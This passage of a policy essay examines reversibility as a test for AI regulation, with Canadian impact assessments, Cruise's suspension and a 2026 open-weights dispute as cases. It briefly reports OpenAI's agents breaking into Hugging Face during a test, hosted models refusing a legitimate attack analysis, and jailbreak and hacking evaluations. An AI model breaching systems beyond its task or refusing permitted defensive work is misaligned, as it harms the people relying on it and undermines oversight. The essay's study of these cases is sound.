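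In one of Tewari's examples, installation costs 2 and the firm expects AI to improve by 80%. If the firm's system would capture a fifth of that improvement, full installation is worth −0.10, a pilot 0.12 and waiting 0.01. If the system would capture four-fifths, full installation is worth 0.36 and becomes the best choice. Full installation and the pilot are worth the same when the system captures about 48%.

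Competition lowers that threshold. If holding back cost the firm 0.1 in lost customers, it would install the system fully once it could capture about 35% of later improvements. A firm whose rivals move first therefore has a reason to commit to a system that is harder to replace, even if it would otherwise have preferred a pilot. The numbers are illustrative, and Tewari works at a firm that invests in AI. The model omits the cost of removing the system later and the losses of anyone outside the firm.

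Adoption figures don't measure how much firms depend on AI agents. Tewari cites recent surveys showing that AI use is spreading quickly among firms, but unevenly across sizes, sectors and types of work. A survey that counts users groups a firm whose agents draft emails with a firm that no longer has anyone who can run the payroll. Measuring dependence would require asking how long each firm could operate without its agents, which is also hard to predict when a firm first installs them.

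### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the argument from firms to whole societies. It argues that governments, markets and cultural institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. For example, a government funded by income tax has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. That reason would weaken if AI did most of the work and the government drew its revenue from the companies running the AI.

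A large deployment of autonomous agents could become irreversible without anyone planning it, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. Each firm or ministry gains by replacing people with AI, and those that refuse fall behind. Companies that grow rich from AI can also spend more on influencing the law, and friendlier laws speed up replacement. People might eventually still have the formal right to reverse these changes but lack the power to do so. Their loss of power would then be irreversible, even though each replacement was reversible at the time.

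Nobody has measured the effect this argument predicts. Its most doubtful step is the link between a state needing its citizens and serving them. Retired people do little paid work, yet many democracies pay them generous pensions, partly because they vote. A defender could reply that workers won those pensions and votes while the state still needed them, and that every democracy so far has needed most of its citizens' work. So past societies can't settle the question. The argument also requires AI to replace people across most of the economy, so it does little to help a regulator decide whether one ministry should install agents this year.

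### Why Cruise could leave the road

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco and other American cities. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country. In November it recalled 950 vehicles to change how their software behaved after a collision.

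Cruise controlled the whole fleet and could take every car off the road. The cars needed a state permit, so a known authority could stop them without first winning a court case. The crash happened on a public street and badly injured someone, which made it hard to overlook. Few people depended on the service, because passengers could take a bus, an ordinary taxi or a driverless car from Cruise's rival, Waymo.

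Even in these favourable conditions, the department nearly missed the most important fact. It said that Cruise at first showed it a video that left out the dragging, but Cruise disputed this account. In 2024 the company admitted giving federal investigators a false report about the crash.

Cruise's withdrawal couldn't undo the woman's injuries, and it became permanent. The company could still apply for its permits again after the suspension, but General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. GM cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the crash was probably not the only reason.

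A provider of hosted agents can stop them all at once, as Cruise could with its cars. But most office agents need no permit, and much of the harm they do is less visible than a crash. Cruise's cars also left the road before many people relied on them. If they had carried half of San Francisco's passengers and the bus and taxi companies had shrunk to match, the same suspension would have stranded much of the city. The department could still have legally ordered it, but would have had a much stronger reason not to.

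### One decision or several

Deploying autonomous agents at scale involves several decisions, which become irreversible at different times. One is what an agent may do without approval, which matters from its first action, even in a test with only a few agents. Regulators or developers can usefully delay this decision while they check that the agents can't reach outside systems and that a person must give approval before an agent publishes or discloses anything. Another decision is where the agents run, which determines whether anyone can stop them all. If they use an open-weight model on their owners' computers, nobody can stop all of them.

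An organisation becomes dependent on its agents when it gives up the alternative, by letting staff go or closing the old system. This usually happens after the launch, so a waiting period before the launch does little to prevent it. A limit on how quickly the organisation may dismantle the alternative would apply while the dependence was forming. The number of agents is a poor guide to whether an organisation can withdraw them. An insurer could put 10,000 agents to work in a day and still withdraw them the next month if its 40 assessors kept handling some claims, while an insurer with a dozen agents and no assessors left could not.

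## How reliably can reversibility be judged in advance?

The insurer in the previous example would be hard to classify because each step was reversible when the company took it. Some governments already use reversibility to decide how closely to examine an AI system, so their officials have to make such judgements. Canada's federal departments must fill in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before using any system that makes or supports official decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit.

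### Canada's questionnaire

The answers place each system at one of four levels, which the table summarises from the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Level | Usual effects | Outside experts consulted | Who may take the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | None | The system | No special approval |
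| II | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | At least one | The system | No special approval |
| III | High; difficult to reverse and ongoing | At least one | A person | The department's most senior official |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | At least two | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

This is a weak form of the rule, and no level requires a fixed waiting period. The directive covers only systems in use, so it would not have applied to a test like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

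The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists four answers to the question on reversibility: "Reversible", "Likely reversible", "Difficult to reverse" and "Irreversible". Officials choose one, then estimate how long the effects could last and explain both answers in one box.

These answers affect the level much less than the table suggests. According to the May 2026 edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a system can score up to 169 points for risk, and its level depends on its share of that total. Level I runs up to 25%, Level II to 50% and Level III to 75%. The 20 questions about impact, including the one on reversibility, account for 52 points, and the questions about data account for 55. The Secretariat set the weights by judging each question's relative significance, according to the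 World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

In one published assessment, the answer "Reversible" scored one point. If each worse answer adds another point, a system with irreversible effects scores only three points more than an identical system with reversible ones, or less than 2% of the total. "Perpetual" rather than "brief" effects would add perhaps three more. But a department that scores at least 80% on a separate set of questions about precautions can deduct 15% from its risk score. For a system with 96 points, that is a deduction of about 14 points, almost five times the gap between the best and worst answers on reversibility. It would lower the system's score to about 82 and move it from Level III to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision.

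Reversibility used to be more prominent, at least in the official description of the impact levels. An older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* distinguished the levels by how reversible and lasting the effects were. The current edition adds the context in which the system operates and the risks of its data, as the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) had proposed. The government amended both the directive and the questionnaire in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

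Under the same instructions, officials who don't know the answer should choose the option with the lowest score, which for this question is "Reversible". A department that doesn't know whether it could undo a system's effects would therefore record them as reversible, and the published form would look the same as if it had checked and found that it could.

### One department's answer

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describe a program for sorting a backlog of cases in Employment Insurance, which pays people who have lost their jobs. When new information arrives about someone's past work, officers may have to recalculate the benefit. There are about 300,000 such cases in a normal year, and there were more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The program predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged,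 so the department can close the cases where it expects no change.

The department chose "Reversible" and "brief", and the system was rated Level I with 30 points. To explain its choices, the department wrote that the program would reduce the backlog and let officers concentrate on more important cases. It pasted the same paragraph into its answers to five other questions. The paragraph doesn't mention how anyone would discover or reverse a mistake.

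Other parts of the form support the answer better. Officers recalculate the benefit if a claimant asks about the file, and staff check a random sample of the cases that the program marks as unchanged. The system also records each decision and the version of the program that made it, so the department could find and reopen a faulty batch.

But the department did not have to notify people affected by a Level I system. The program also dealt mainly with claims that had ended or gone dormant, and someone who stopped claiming two years ago has little reason to ask about their file. The department described the worst case as the program marking a claim as unchanged when the claimant is owed more. It reported that the program identified unchanged claims correctly 90% of the time. If this means that one in ten closed cases is wrong, closing 100,000 cases would leave 10,000 people with the wrong benefit,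 some too high and some too low. An officer could correct any of these errors, but might never hear from the person affected.

Rating the effects as irreversible and perpetual would probably not have changed the level. It would have added six points, raising the score from 30 to 36, which is 21% on the current scale and still Level I. The comparison is rough because the department used an older version of the form.

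Nobody appears to have published a check of this answer against what happened to the closed claims. One assessment isn't enough to tell how departments usually answer, but it shows that a department could publish this answer without explaining it.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the official assessment of another Canadian system, which sorts visa applications by risk, with what applicants wrote on Reddit. It found that waiting and uncertainty did real harm that the assessment did not adequately capture. People who post about a visa on Reddit may be having more trouble than most, so the posts don't show how common these harms are. Still, they point to an effect that is easy to miss. A refused student can apply again and get a visa, but not in time for the term that has already begun.

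### Europe's exception

The European Union's AI Act tries to prevent this mistake. Article 7 lets the European Commission add uses to the list of high-risk AI systems, which must meet stricter requirements. Article 7(2) lists eleven factors for it to consider, including how easily people can correct or reverse a system's results with the technical means available. Results that harm health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible.

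Under this exception, a company can't argue that a discriminatory rejection hardly matters because a court could overturn it. But the exception also means that the factor rarely helps the Commission decide which uses to add to the list. The Commission may add a use only if it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the law already treats harm of that kind as hard to reverse, so the factor will nearly always favour adding the use.

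European legislators largely avoided having to predict reversibility by deciding in advance whether certain kinds of harm count as reversible. This is more reliable than asking each developer to judge, because it is usually easier to identify the kind of harm than to predict whether anyone will repair it. But the resulting test measures severity more than reversibility.

### How similar forecasts have fared

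Nobody appears to have compared advance judgements of whether AI decisions were reversible with what happened later. Such a study would need a record of each original judgement and a real attempt to undo the decision. Canada's published assessments record the judgements, but organisations rarely try to undo a system that seems to be working, so a wrong judgement can go unnoticed.

Other fields have scored forecasts more carefully, though mostly forecasts of harm or demand. Medicines are a useful comparison because regulators can withdraw their approval. *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser et al., 2002) followed 548 drugs approved in the United States between 1975 and 1999. Manufacturers withdrew 16 of them, half within two years of introduction, and 45 drugs acquired a new warning of the most serious kind. Half of these warnings and withdrawals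 came more than seven years after the drug was introduced. A regulator who expected to find any serious problem within a year or two would have been wrong about many of them. These drugs had already been through clinical trials, which few AI systems have.

Environmental impact statements are more like Canada's assessments, because a project's developer usually pays for them. Ralf Buckley (1991) audited the measurable predictions in Australian statements and found an average accuracy of 44%, where 100% would mean that the impact was exactly as predicted. Predictions that underestimated the damage were less accurate than those that overestimated it.

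The closest thing to a scored test of reversibility comes from the study of introduced plants, since a plant that spreads widely is very hard to remove. Australian officials use a 49-question test to decide which new plants to let in. Doria Gordon and colleagues (2008) reviewed trials of it in several parts of the world and found that it identified about 90% of the major invaders and cleared about 70% of the harmless plants.

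That is a good record, but the researchers tested the questions on plants whose behaviour was already known, and several of the questions ask whether the plant has become a weed elsewhere. A new AI system usually has no such history, and evidence from other firms or countries may come too late to help.

Campaigns to eradicate pests are a more direct test, because people rarely start one they expect to fail. Therese Pluess and colleagues (2012) examined well over a hundred campaigns against introduced plants, invertebrates and plant diseases, and found that about half had succeeded. Campaigns that nobody wrote up may have done better or worse. Even so, people who had studied a pest and judged that they could remove it were often wrong.

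### Why officials get it wrong

The Canadian question concerns the effects of a decision about a client. An official filling in the form will naturally imagine one person's claim, which an officer can correct. But judging the system requires considering what happens if it makes the same mistake in 100,000 claims before anyone notices. Robodebt's debts were easy to cancel individually but not all together. A form could reduce this misjudgment by asking how the department would find every affected case and how long it would take to correct them all.

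Officials may also call a decision reversible because the system is easy to correct, forgetting its effects on people. In June 2022 an update to ArriveCAN, the Canadian government's app for travellers during the pandemic, wrongly told about 10,000 people to quarantine. Engineers could fix the app, but they couldn't give anyone back the days spent at home or the work missed.

Dependence is harder to allow for because it hasn't developed when officials make the assessment. In the 2025 text, Canadian departments must say whether a non-automated alternative would be available during a long outage, and whether the project will greatly change the number of staff or their roles. These questions are useful but separate from the one on reversibility, and the answers are usually most reassuring at the start. A department that still employs all its officers can truthfully say that they could take over,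 even if it plans to let a third of them go within two years.

Sometimes people don't know where a point of no return lies until they have passed it. In July 1992 Canada closed its northern cod fishery off Newfoundland after years of overfishing. The government expected the closure to last two years, but the cod did not recover in that time, and the closure didn't formally end until 2024. A firm approaching the tipping point in Battu's model of lost skills would likewise see only a gradual decline, and couldn't tell which year was the last in which it could still recover.

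Finally, the person answering often has a reason to prefer one answer. In Canada, the department's own staff fill in the form, and a Level III rating means a human must take the final decision, which removes much of the saving that led the department to automate. Forecasts for rail projects show what can happen in that situation. Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2005) compared the forecast and actual traffic for 210 transport projects and found that, on average, the rail lines carried about half the passengers forecast. Road forecasts were often wrong too, but not consistently too high. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attributed much of the difference to politics, since promoters of rail lines compete for public money and high forecasts help them win it. Other researchers attributed more of the error to honest optimism or to changes made after the forecast.

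That incentive would be stronger under the strong form of the rule. A Canadian department gains at most a few points by calling its effects reversible, but a developer who made the same claim under the strong form would avoid the whole delay. The developer might keep an off switch that it never intended to use, or promise to retain the old system and then quietly close it. A project's opponents, including its competitors, would have an incentive to call it irreversible. Officials can rely less on either side's claims when more depends on the answer.

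### Collingridge's dilemma

The philosopher David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have adapted to it, so changing it has become slow and expensive.

This dilemma is especially awkward for a rule that sorts decisions in advance. The insurer's case showed that a judgement can be correct at launch and wrong a few years later. So a "reversible" label needs a date, or at least a condition under which it stops being true.

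Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct cheaply, and avoiding those that require a huge commitment before anyone has learned much. Gans similarly suggests that governments fund several kinds of AI design, including unpopular ones, so that there is an alternative if the dominant kind proves harmful. He cites research on nuclear power, where military needs shaped the choice of reactor more than safety or efficiency did, and other designs fell behind. Under this approach, governments might spend money on designs that nobody ever needs, but they would not have to guess which ones would be hard to abandon.

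The dilemma is much weaker for open-weight models. Before publication, a developer may know little about how people will use a model, but it knows almost exactly when it will lose control of the files. Microsoft could tell that it might not get WizardLM-2 back without predicting how people would use it. An official can make a similarly confident judgement about an agent that is about to disclose private data, because disclosure, like publication, is a known act that can't be undone.

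An official who can name such an act should usually be able to classify the decision. When reversal depends on how staff, customers or competitors adapt, a prediction made at launch is much less reliable, and the official should expect to repeat the assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat accepts that risks are hard to anticipate fully during development. It requires departments to review their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change, and suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people or operate in fast-changing conditions.

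The scheduled reviews matter more for dependence, which can grow while the system stays the same. Even then, a department may repeat its old answer. A better check would be to switch the system off for a few days and see whether the staff can still do the work, much as a company tests its backups by restoring from them. That would cause some disruption, and a short trial might not reveal everything, but the department would no longer be relying only on a prediction. If it refused because the disruption would be too great, that would show that the system is already hard to remove.

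### What a wrong answer costs

Officials will still misjudge whether some decisions are reversible, so it matters which mistake is worse. Gans's model lets us compare the two mistakes, using the earlier example with a benefit of 1, damage of 3 and learning only through use. Suppose the planner doesn't know whether adoption will be reversible and must choose between the best policy for reversible adoption and the best policy for irreversible adoption.

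| | 30% chance that the technology is harmful | 45% chance that the technology is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy if adoption is reversible | Adopt fully | Adopt fully |
| Best policy if adoption is irreversible | Adopt about 59% | Adopt nothing |
| Loss from treating a reversible decision as irreversible | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Loss from treating an irreversible decision as reversible | 0.09 | 0.67 |
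| Confidence in irreversibility needed to choose the cautious policy | 74% | 18% |

The losses in the first column come from the values worked out earlier. Unnecessary caution yields 0.47 instead of 0.73, and haste yields 0.19 instead of 0.28. If p is the probability that the decision is irreversible, caution is better when

p × 0.09 > (1 − p) × 0.26

which, without the rounding, requires p to be above 74%.

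In the second column, full adoption is worth 0.145 if it is reversible and −0.665 if it isn't, while adopting nothing is worth zero. The planner should therefore refuse once p passes 0.145 / (0.145 + 0.665), or about 18%. With a 30% chance of harm, an official could be fairly sure that a decision was irreversible and still be right to let it go ahead in full, whereas with a 45% chance, a modest suspicion of irreversibility would be enough reason to stop it.

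Reversibility affects which policy is best only when the probability of harm is between about 21% and 49%, the two limits for full adoption given earlier. Whether or not adoption can be reversed, full adoption is best below that range and adopting nothing is best above it. Within the range, the confidence in irreversibility needed to choose the cautious policy falls from nearly 100% to nearly zero as harm becomes more likely.

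Officials have to estimate how likely a decision is to be harmful before they can know how sure they need to be that it is irreversible. In the model, a fairly small error in that estimate, between 30% and 45%, changes the required confidence more than fourfold. This is a serious problem for the claim that officials can judge reversibility instead of predicting harm.

The planner can also do better than choosing between two fixed policies. With a 30% chance of harm, the expected value of adopting a share x is

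0.09 + 0.64x − 0.54px²

so the best share is 0.64 / 1.08p, up to a maximum of full adoption. The planner should start holding back once p passes about 59%. At 80% it should adopt about 74%, and if it is certain that adoption is irreversible it should adopt 59%. The gain from this extra precision is small. At the 74% threshold, the best intermediate share is worth 0.34, compared with 0.33 for either fixed policy. But the official no longer has to give a yes or a no, so a slight change of opinion leads to a slight change of policy. That is an advantage of the weak form.

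These figures also show when a test for reversibility is worth using. Suppose 100 of 1,000 decisions are irreversible, and officials have a test as accurate as the Australian one for plants. It would hold back 90 of the irreversible decisions and 270 of the 900 reversible ones, so only a quarter of the decisions it held back would be irreversible.

If each decision had a 45% chance of harm, the test would help, because a quarter of the decisions it held back would be irreversible and only 18% would need to be. Total losses from misclassification would be about 46, compared with 67 if officials let everything proceed and 131 if they refused everything. If each decision had a 30% chance of harm, 74% of the decisions held back would need to be irreversible. Slowing those decisions would then lose about 71, while ignoring the test would lose only 9. Obeying even an accurate test could do harm,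 because reversible decisions are so much more common that the test would hold many of them back by mistake.

A lenient assessor can do as well as a strict one on this measure. Suppose the lenient assessor identifies only 40 of the 100 irreversible decisions but wrongly holds back just 45 reversible ones. With a 45% chance of harm, the total loss is again about 46. But the strict assessor's losses are mostly benefits people never received, while the lenient assessor's are mostly damage from systems nobody can withdraw. A government that cares who bears the loss would have reason to treat the two differently.

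All these calculations assume a risk-neutral planner, which cares only about the average result. Such a planner treats a 30% chance of damage worth 3 much like a 3% chance of damage worth 30, since the expected damage is the same. It would need about 74% confidence that a decision was irreversible before slowing it in the first case, and about 72% in the second. A planner willing to give up some average benefit to avoid the worst outcome would slow the decision on weaker evidence, especially in the second case.

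## What does delay cost, and is severity a better test?

In Gans's model, a planner who waits loses one period's benefits and then faces the same choice again. In practice the choice may be worse by then, because customers may have settled on a foreign rival or companies that profit from the restriction may have learned to defend it. A government that delays to avoid one irreversible mistake could therefore make another. Critics also object that reversibility is the wrong test, since some irreversible decisions are harmless and some reversible ones do great damage.

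### The open-weights dispute of 2026

Both objections came up in the summer of 2026. On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched a hosted model, Kimi K3, and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. According to AKE Group's business-risk briefing *China* (2026), independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several combined tests, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Trump administration was already weighing sanctions against Chinese laboratories it accused of copying American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

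American companies replied on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories. Google and OpenAI signed late, and Anthropic did not sign.

The signatories accepted that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They still asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions", which they thought would weaken competition or push innovation abroad. They thought open weights let a university or a small company build on an advanced model without paying to train one, keep customers from depending on a single provider, and let network defenders use tools as good as the attackers'.

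Many signatories had money at stake. Nvidia, for instance, sells the chips that open-weight models run on. Anthropic, which sells access to hosted models, had the opposite interest.

### Losses that may outlast a delay

Some benefits matter only at a particular time. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model they could run themselves, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, had released it only a month earlier. If a rule had delayed the release by two months, Hugging Face would have had to use an older model, and getting GLM-5.2 in August would not have helped.

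Most benefits lost to delay are less dramatic. A firm that gets a cheaper model six months late loses six months of savings, then catches up. The loss lasts longer if the delay changes whose models people use.

The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank that favours competition in AI, thinks this is already happening. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 36.5% for American ones. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, the Chinese share rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to more than 45% by April 2026.

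The OpenRouter figures are weak evidence of lasting loss, though. Chinese models gained that business in about a year and a half, so many of those customers must find it easy to switch and could switch back. Switching would be harder for a ministry that has retrained a Chinese model on its own records and built several services around it. An article in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, compares open-weight models with the cheap Chinese telephone equipment that poorer countries bought two decades ago. Ethiopia needed years and a second Chinese supplier to recover its bargaining position. But a country replacing a model mainly has to repeat the retraining and testing, without replacing physical equipment as it would for a telephone network.

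The suspension of Fable 5 in June gave rivals a selling point. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model without borders, and Lawfare wrote that the timing was not a coincidence. Nobody can train such a model in a day, so the order could have affected only when it was released and how it was promoted. Senators argued in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) that the administration's unpredictable approach gave buyers more reason to choose Chinese models.

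Large companies may also come to support a restriction if only they can afford to comply with it, because it keeps smaller competitors out. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule controlling exports of some model weights, though, as *The Open Weight Paradox* explains, it excluded weights that were already public. The next administration rescinded the rule that May. The government also lifted its order on Fable 5 after 18 days. Large American companies wanted both restrictions gone, so these examples are weak evidence of how long a restriction would last if such companies benefited from it.

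The Manhattan Institute proposes a way to make delay less harmful. AI companies want an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate against security threats. In return for the exemption, they would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators had checked the risks. American open releases are occasional and voluntary, so a developer can't plan around the next one. A hospital that needs a model in March might wait for one due in June, but it won't wait for one that may never come. However, a promised date puts pressure on the evaluators to approve the model, and the date becomes less dependable if they can refuse.

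Announcing a restriction can also speed up the releases it is meant to slow. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed requiring licences to export the weights of its most advanced models, which CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026) describes as a potential shift in Beijing's long embrace of open weights. The draft doesn't cover weights that are already public, so Chinese companies have a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out. A temporary requirement to register exports in advance may help officials see what is leaving. The Commerce Ministry also promised automatic licences for some open-source work, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, so the final rule may cause less delay than it seems to.

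### What does delaying one developer buy?

The research organisation Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many tests. On this index, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best hosted ones on average since January 2026.

Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a model as good as the best hosted one. If rivals keep up their usual pace, somebody else will publish an equally good model about four months later. A government that holds back this one developer for a year therefore delays the open release of a model that good by about four months. The government gains about two months if the developer's model is two months behind the best hosted one, and nothing if it is four or more months behind.

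By this measure, OpenAI's postponement of gpt-oss did not keep any general ability from the public. The larger gpt-oss model scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek's R1-0528, which anyone could download from May 2025, scores 142.2, and a model that Alibaba released eleven days before gpt-oss scores 145.8. The margins of error overlap, but there is no sign that gpt-oss was ahead.

Ordinary users lose about the same four months, since after that they can use the rival's model. For the rest of the year, the delay prevents little misuse and deprives few people of anything. It mostly moves customers from the delayed developer to its rivals.

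That may make things worse if the rivals' models are less safe. In a 2025 evaluation that the Manhattan Institute cites, US government testers used common tricks to get round models' safeguards, and DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. A determined attacker can strip the safeguards from any downloaded model, but a business that puts a chatbot on its website relies on those safeguards.

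The four-month figure is uncertain. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearer eight months. In hacking, the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Rivals may also depend on the developer that the government delays. The White House science adviser has said that Moonshot used replies from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If such copying is common, delaying the best hosted models would also slow the open-weight models that follow them, and so gain more time than the calculation suggests.

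Whether four months is enough depends on what defenders have to do. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a later Chinese open-weight model, could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser by studying fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, at a cost of about $1,000 for each of six versions. Four months would be ample time to send out a browser update, but preparing for a new virus would take several years even in the best case, according to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

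A delay that bound every developer would prevent much more harm than a delay that bound only one. If the release added 10 units of harm a month, delaying one developer for a year would avoid about 40 units, because a rival would supply the same ability from the fifth month. Delaying all developers for a year would avoid 120. So the value of delay depends heavily on whether foreign developers face it too.

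### Does American testing cover Chinese models?

In August 2026 the US government finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced hosted models before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the text explicitly states that it should not be read as restricting open models after their release. Officials told companies that the government might extend the framework to open-weight models, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*. The White House had still not published the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so the exemption is known only from people's descriptions of it.

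The exemption covers both American and Chinese open-weight models, but governments have still tested at least one Chinese model. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for evaluating AI, and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. They published preliminary results on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights.

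In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. When asked to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks, it never gained full control of the target, whereas the best models did so in about half the cases. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

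The testers called their results preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. But they produced useful evidence within a week, so testing need not cause a long delay. They had no power to postpone the release of the weights, so a worse result would have served only as a warning.

### Severity and precaution

The second objection, that reversibility is the wrong test, has a long history in environmental law. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed that scientific uncertainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of "serious or irreversible damage". This is a moderate version of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against a danger before they can prove it. Scientists and campaigners who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 went further and called for precautions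 whenever an activity threatens harm.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, because precautions carry risks too. A ban on a new drug protects some patients from side effects but leaves others with the disease. The objection that delay can do irreversible harm is a specific case of this argument.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposed two narrower principles. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should be willing to pay to keep the option of preventing it later. This is the option value argument again. When an outcome could be catastrophic, regulators should take special care to avoid the worst case, particularly if they can't assign probabilities.

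The second principle is a severity test, and it applies whether or not anyone could reverse the decision. Under it, a regulator could not approve a very dangerous hosted model on the sole ground that the provider could switch it off. The first principle still requires some idea of the stakes, because every decision is irreversible in the trivial sense that no one can go back in time.

A severity test requires officials to predict harm, which a reversibility test seemed to let them avoid. This is less of a disadvantage than it looks, because officials already need an estimate of harm to know how sure they must be that a decision is irreversible. It is harder to know what to do when the estimate is poor. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that governments should permit powerful open-weight models by default and restrict them only on reasonably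 confident evidence of a risk that less burdensome measures can't control. That is sensible for reversible decisions, but when a release is irreversible, the evidence may arrive too late to inform the decision.

As a more cautious fallback, the article would accept compulsory outside evaluations before release and a written explanation of the developer's decision.

### Capability

Amodei asks for something similar in his reply to the July letter. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He wants compulsory pre-release testing of all sufficiently capable models, open-weight or hosted, to check whether they help with hacking or biological weapons, or behave in ways that escape human control. Less capable models would be exempt.

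He agrees that nobody can withdraw published weights and sees this as one reason open-weight models may be riskier. But he thinks regulators should use the tests to decide whether a particular model is too dangerous, rather than decide beforehand. His proposal would also have caught the hosted models that did so badly in OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 tests, but only if testing had begun before the companies ran them internally.

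Amodei also disputes the signatories' claim about defence and thinks wide access is at least as likely to help attackers. There is evidence for both positions. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to analyse an intrusion after hosted models refused to help, while the Firefox experiment turned a similar model into a cheap source of attacks. Testing can measure a model's ability to attack, but predicting how many defenders a release would help is much harder.

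A capability test also needs a threshold for which models it covers. China's draft rule has three, covering models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, models with at least 2 trillion parameters, and models among the world's top ten on a recognised ranking. According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by 20 October is thought to have passed the first threshold, but Kimi K3 passes the second with its 2.8 trillion parameters. A company could deliberately keep a model just below 2 trillion parameters. Rankings are harder to evade, but different organisations produce different ones.

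Capability tests can at least be repeated and compared, unlike most forecasts about society. China's officials seem to be moving towards a capability test. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe a system in which developers could freely publish models with basic abilities, the most advanced models would need a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China. If both governments tested models before publication, a delay might gain more than four months. Amodei thinks some cooperation is possible because neither government wants anyone to build biological weapons with AI.

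### Marginal risk

Dries Buytaert, who founded the website software Drupal, would set the bar for blocking a release higher. In *Responsibility follows control*, he calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting open weights. But he would want clear evidence on two questions before a government blocked a release:

1. Would the release make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with hosted models and other tools that people can already use?
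2. Would blocking it meaningfully reduce the danger, and not just move access to another country or channel?

By catastrophic he means mass casualties or something comparable, not fraud or ordinary abuse. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that level, though he expected one eventually would. He applies the two questions only to blocking a release. For everything else he would regulate whoever controls the relevant choice, as governments do when they set safety standards for car makers and separately license drivers. For example, an organisation that connects an agent to its database would be responsible for what the agent may delete.

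The reversibility rule leaves out his second question. The four-month estimate suggests that a single government would often have to answer no, especially for a model that is no better than the ones people can already download. But if every government reasons this way, they will all permit the release. The United States would not block a model because China would publish a similar one, and China would do the same, even if both would prefer that neither model were public. A government could therefore ask the second question twice, once about acting alone and once about acting with others.

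The first question is also less strict than it sounds if hosted models count as existing tools. A provider can ban an attacker from a hosted model but not from a downloaded copy, so comparing the two models' scores would understate what the release adds.

### Four decisions

The table applies the strong form of the reversibility rule and its three alternatives to four decisions. "Highly capable" describes a model that could plausibly give serious help to an attacker. The benefits program resembles Robodebt.

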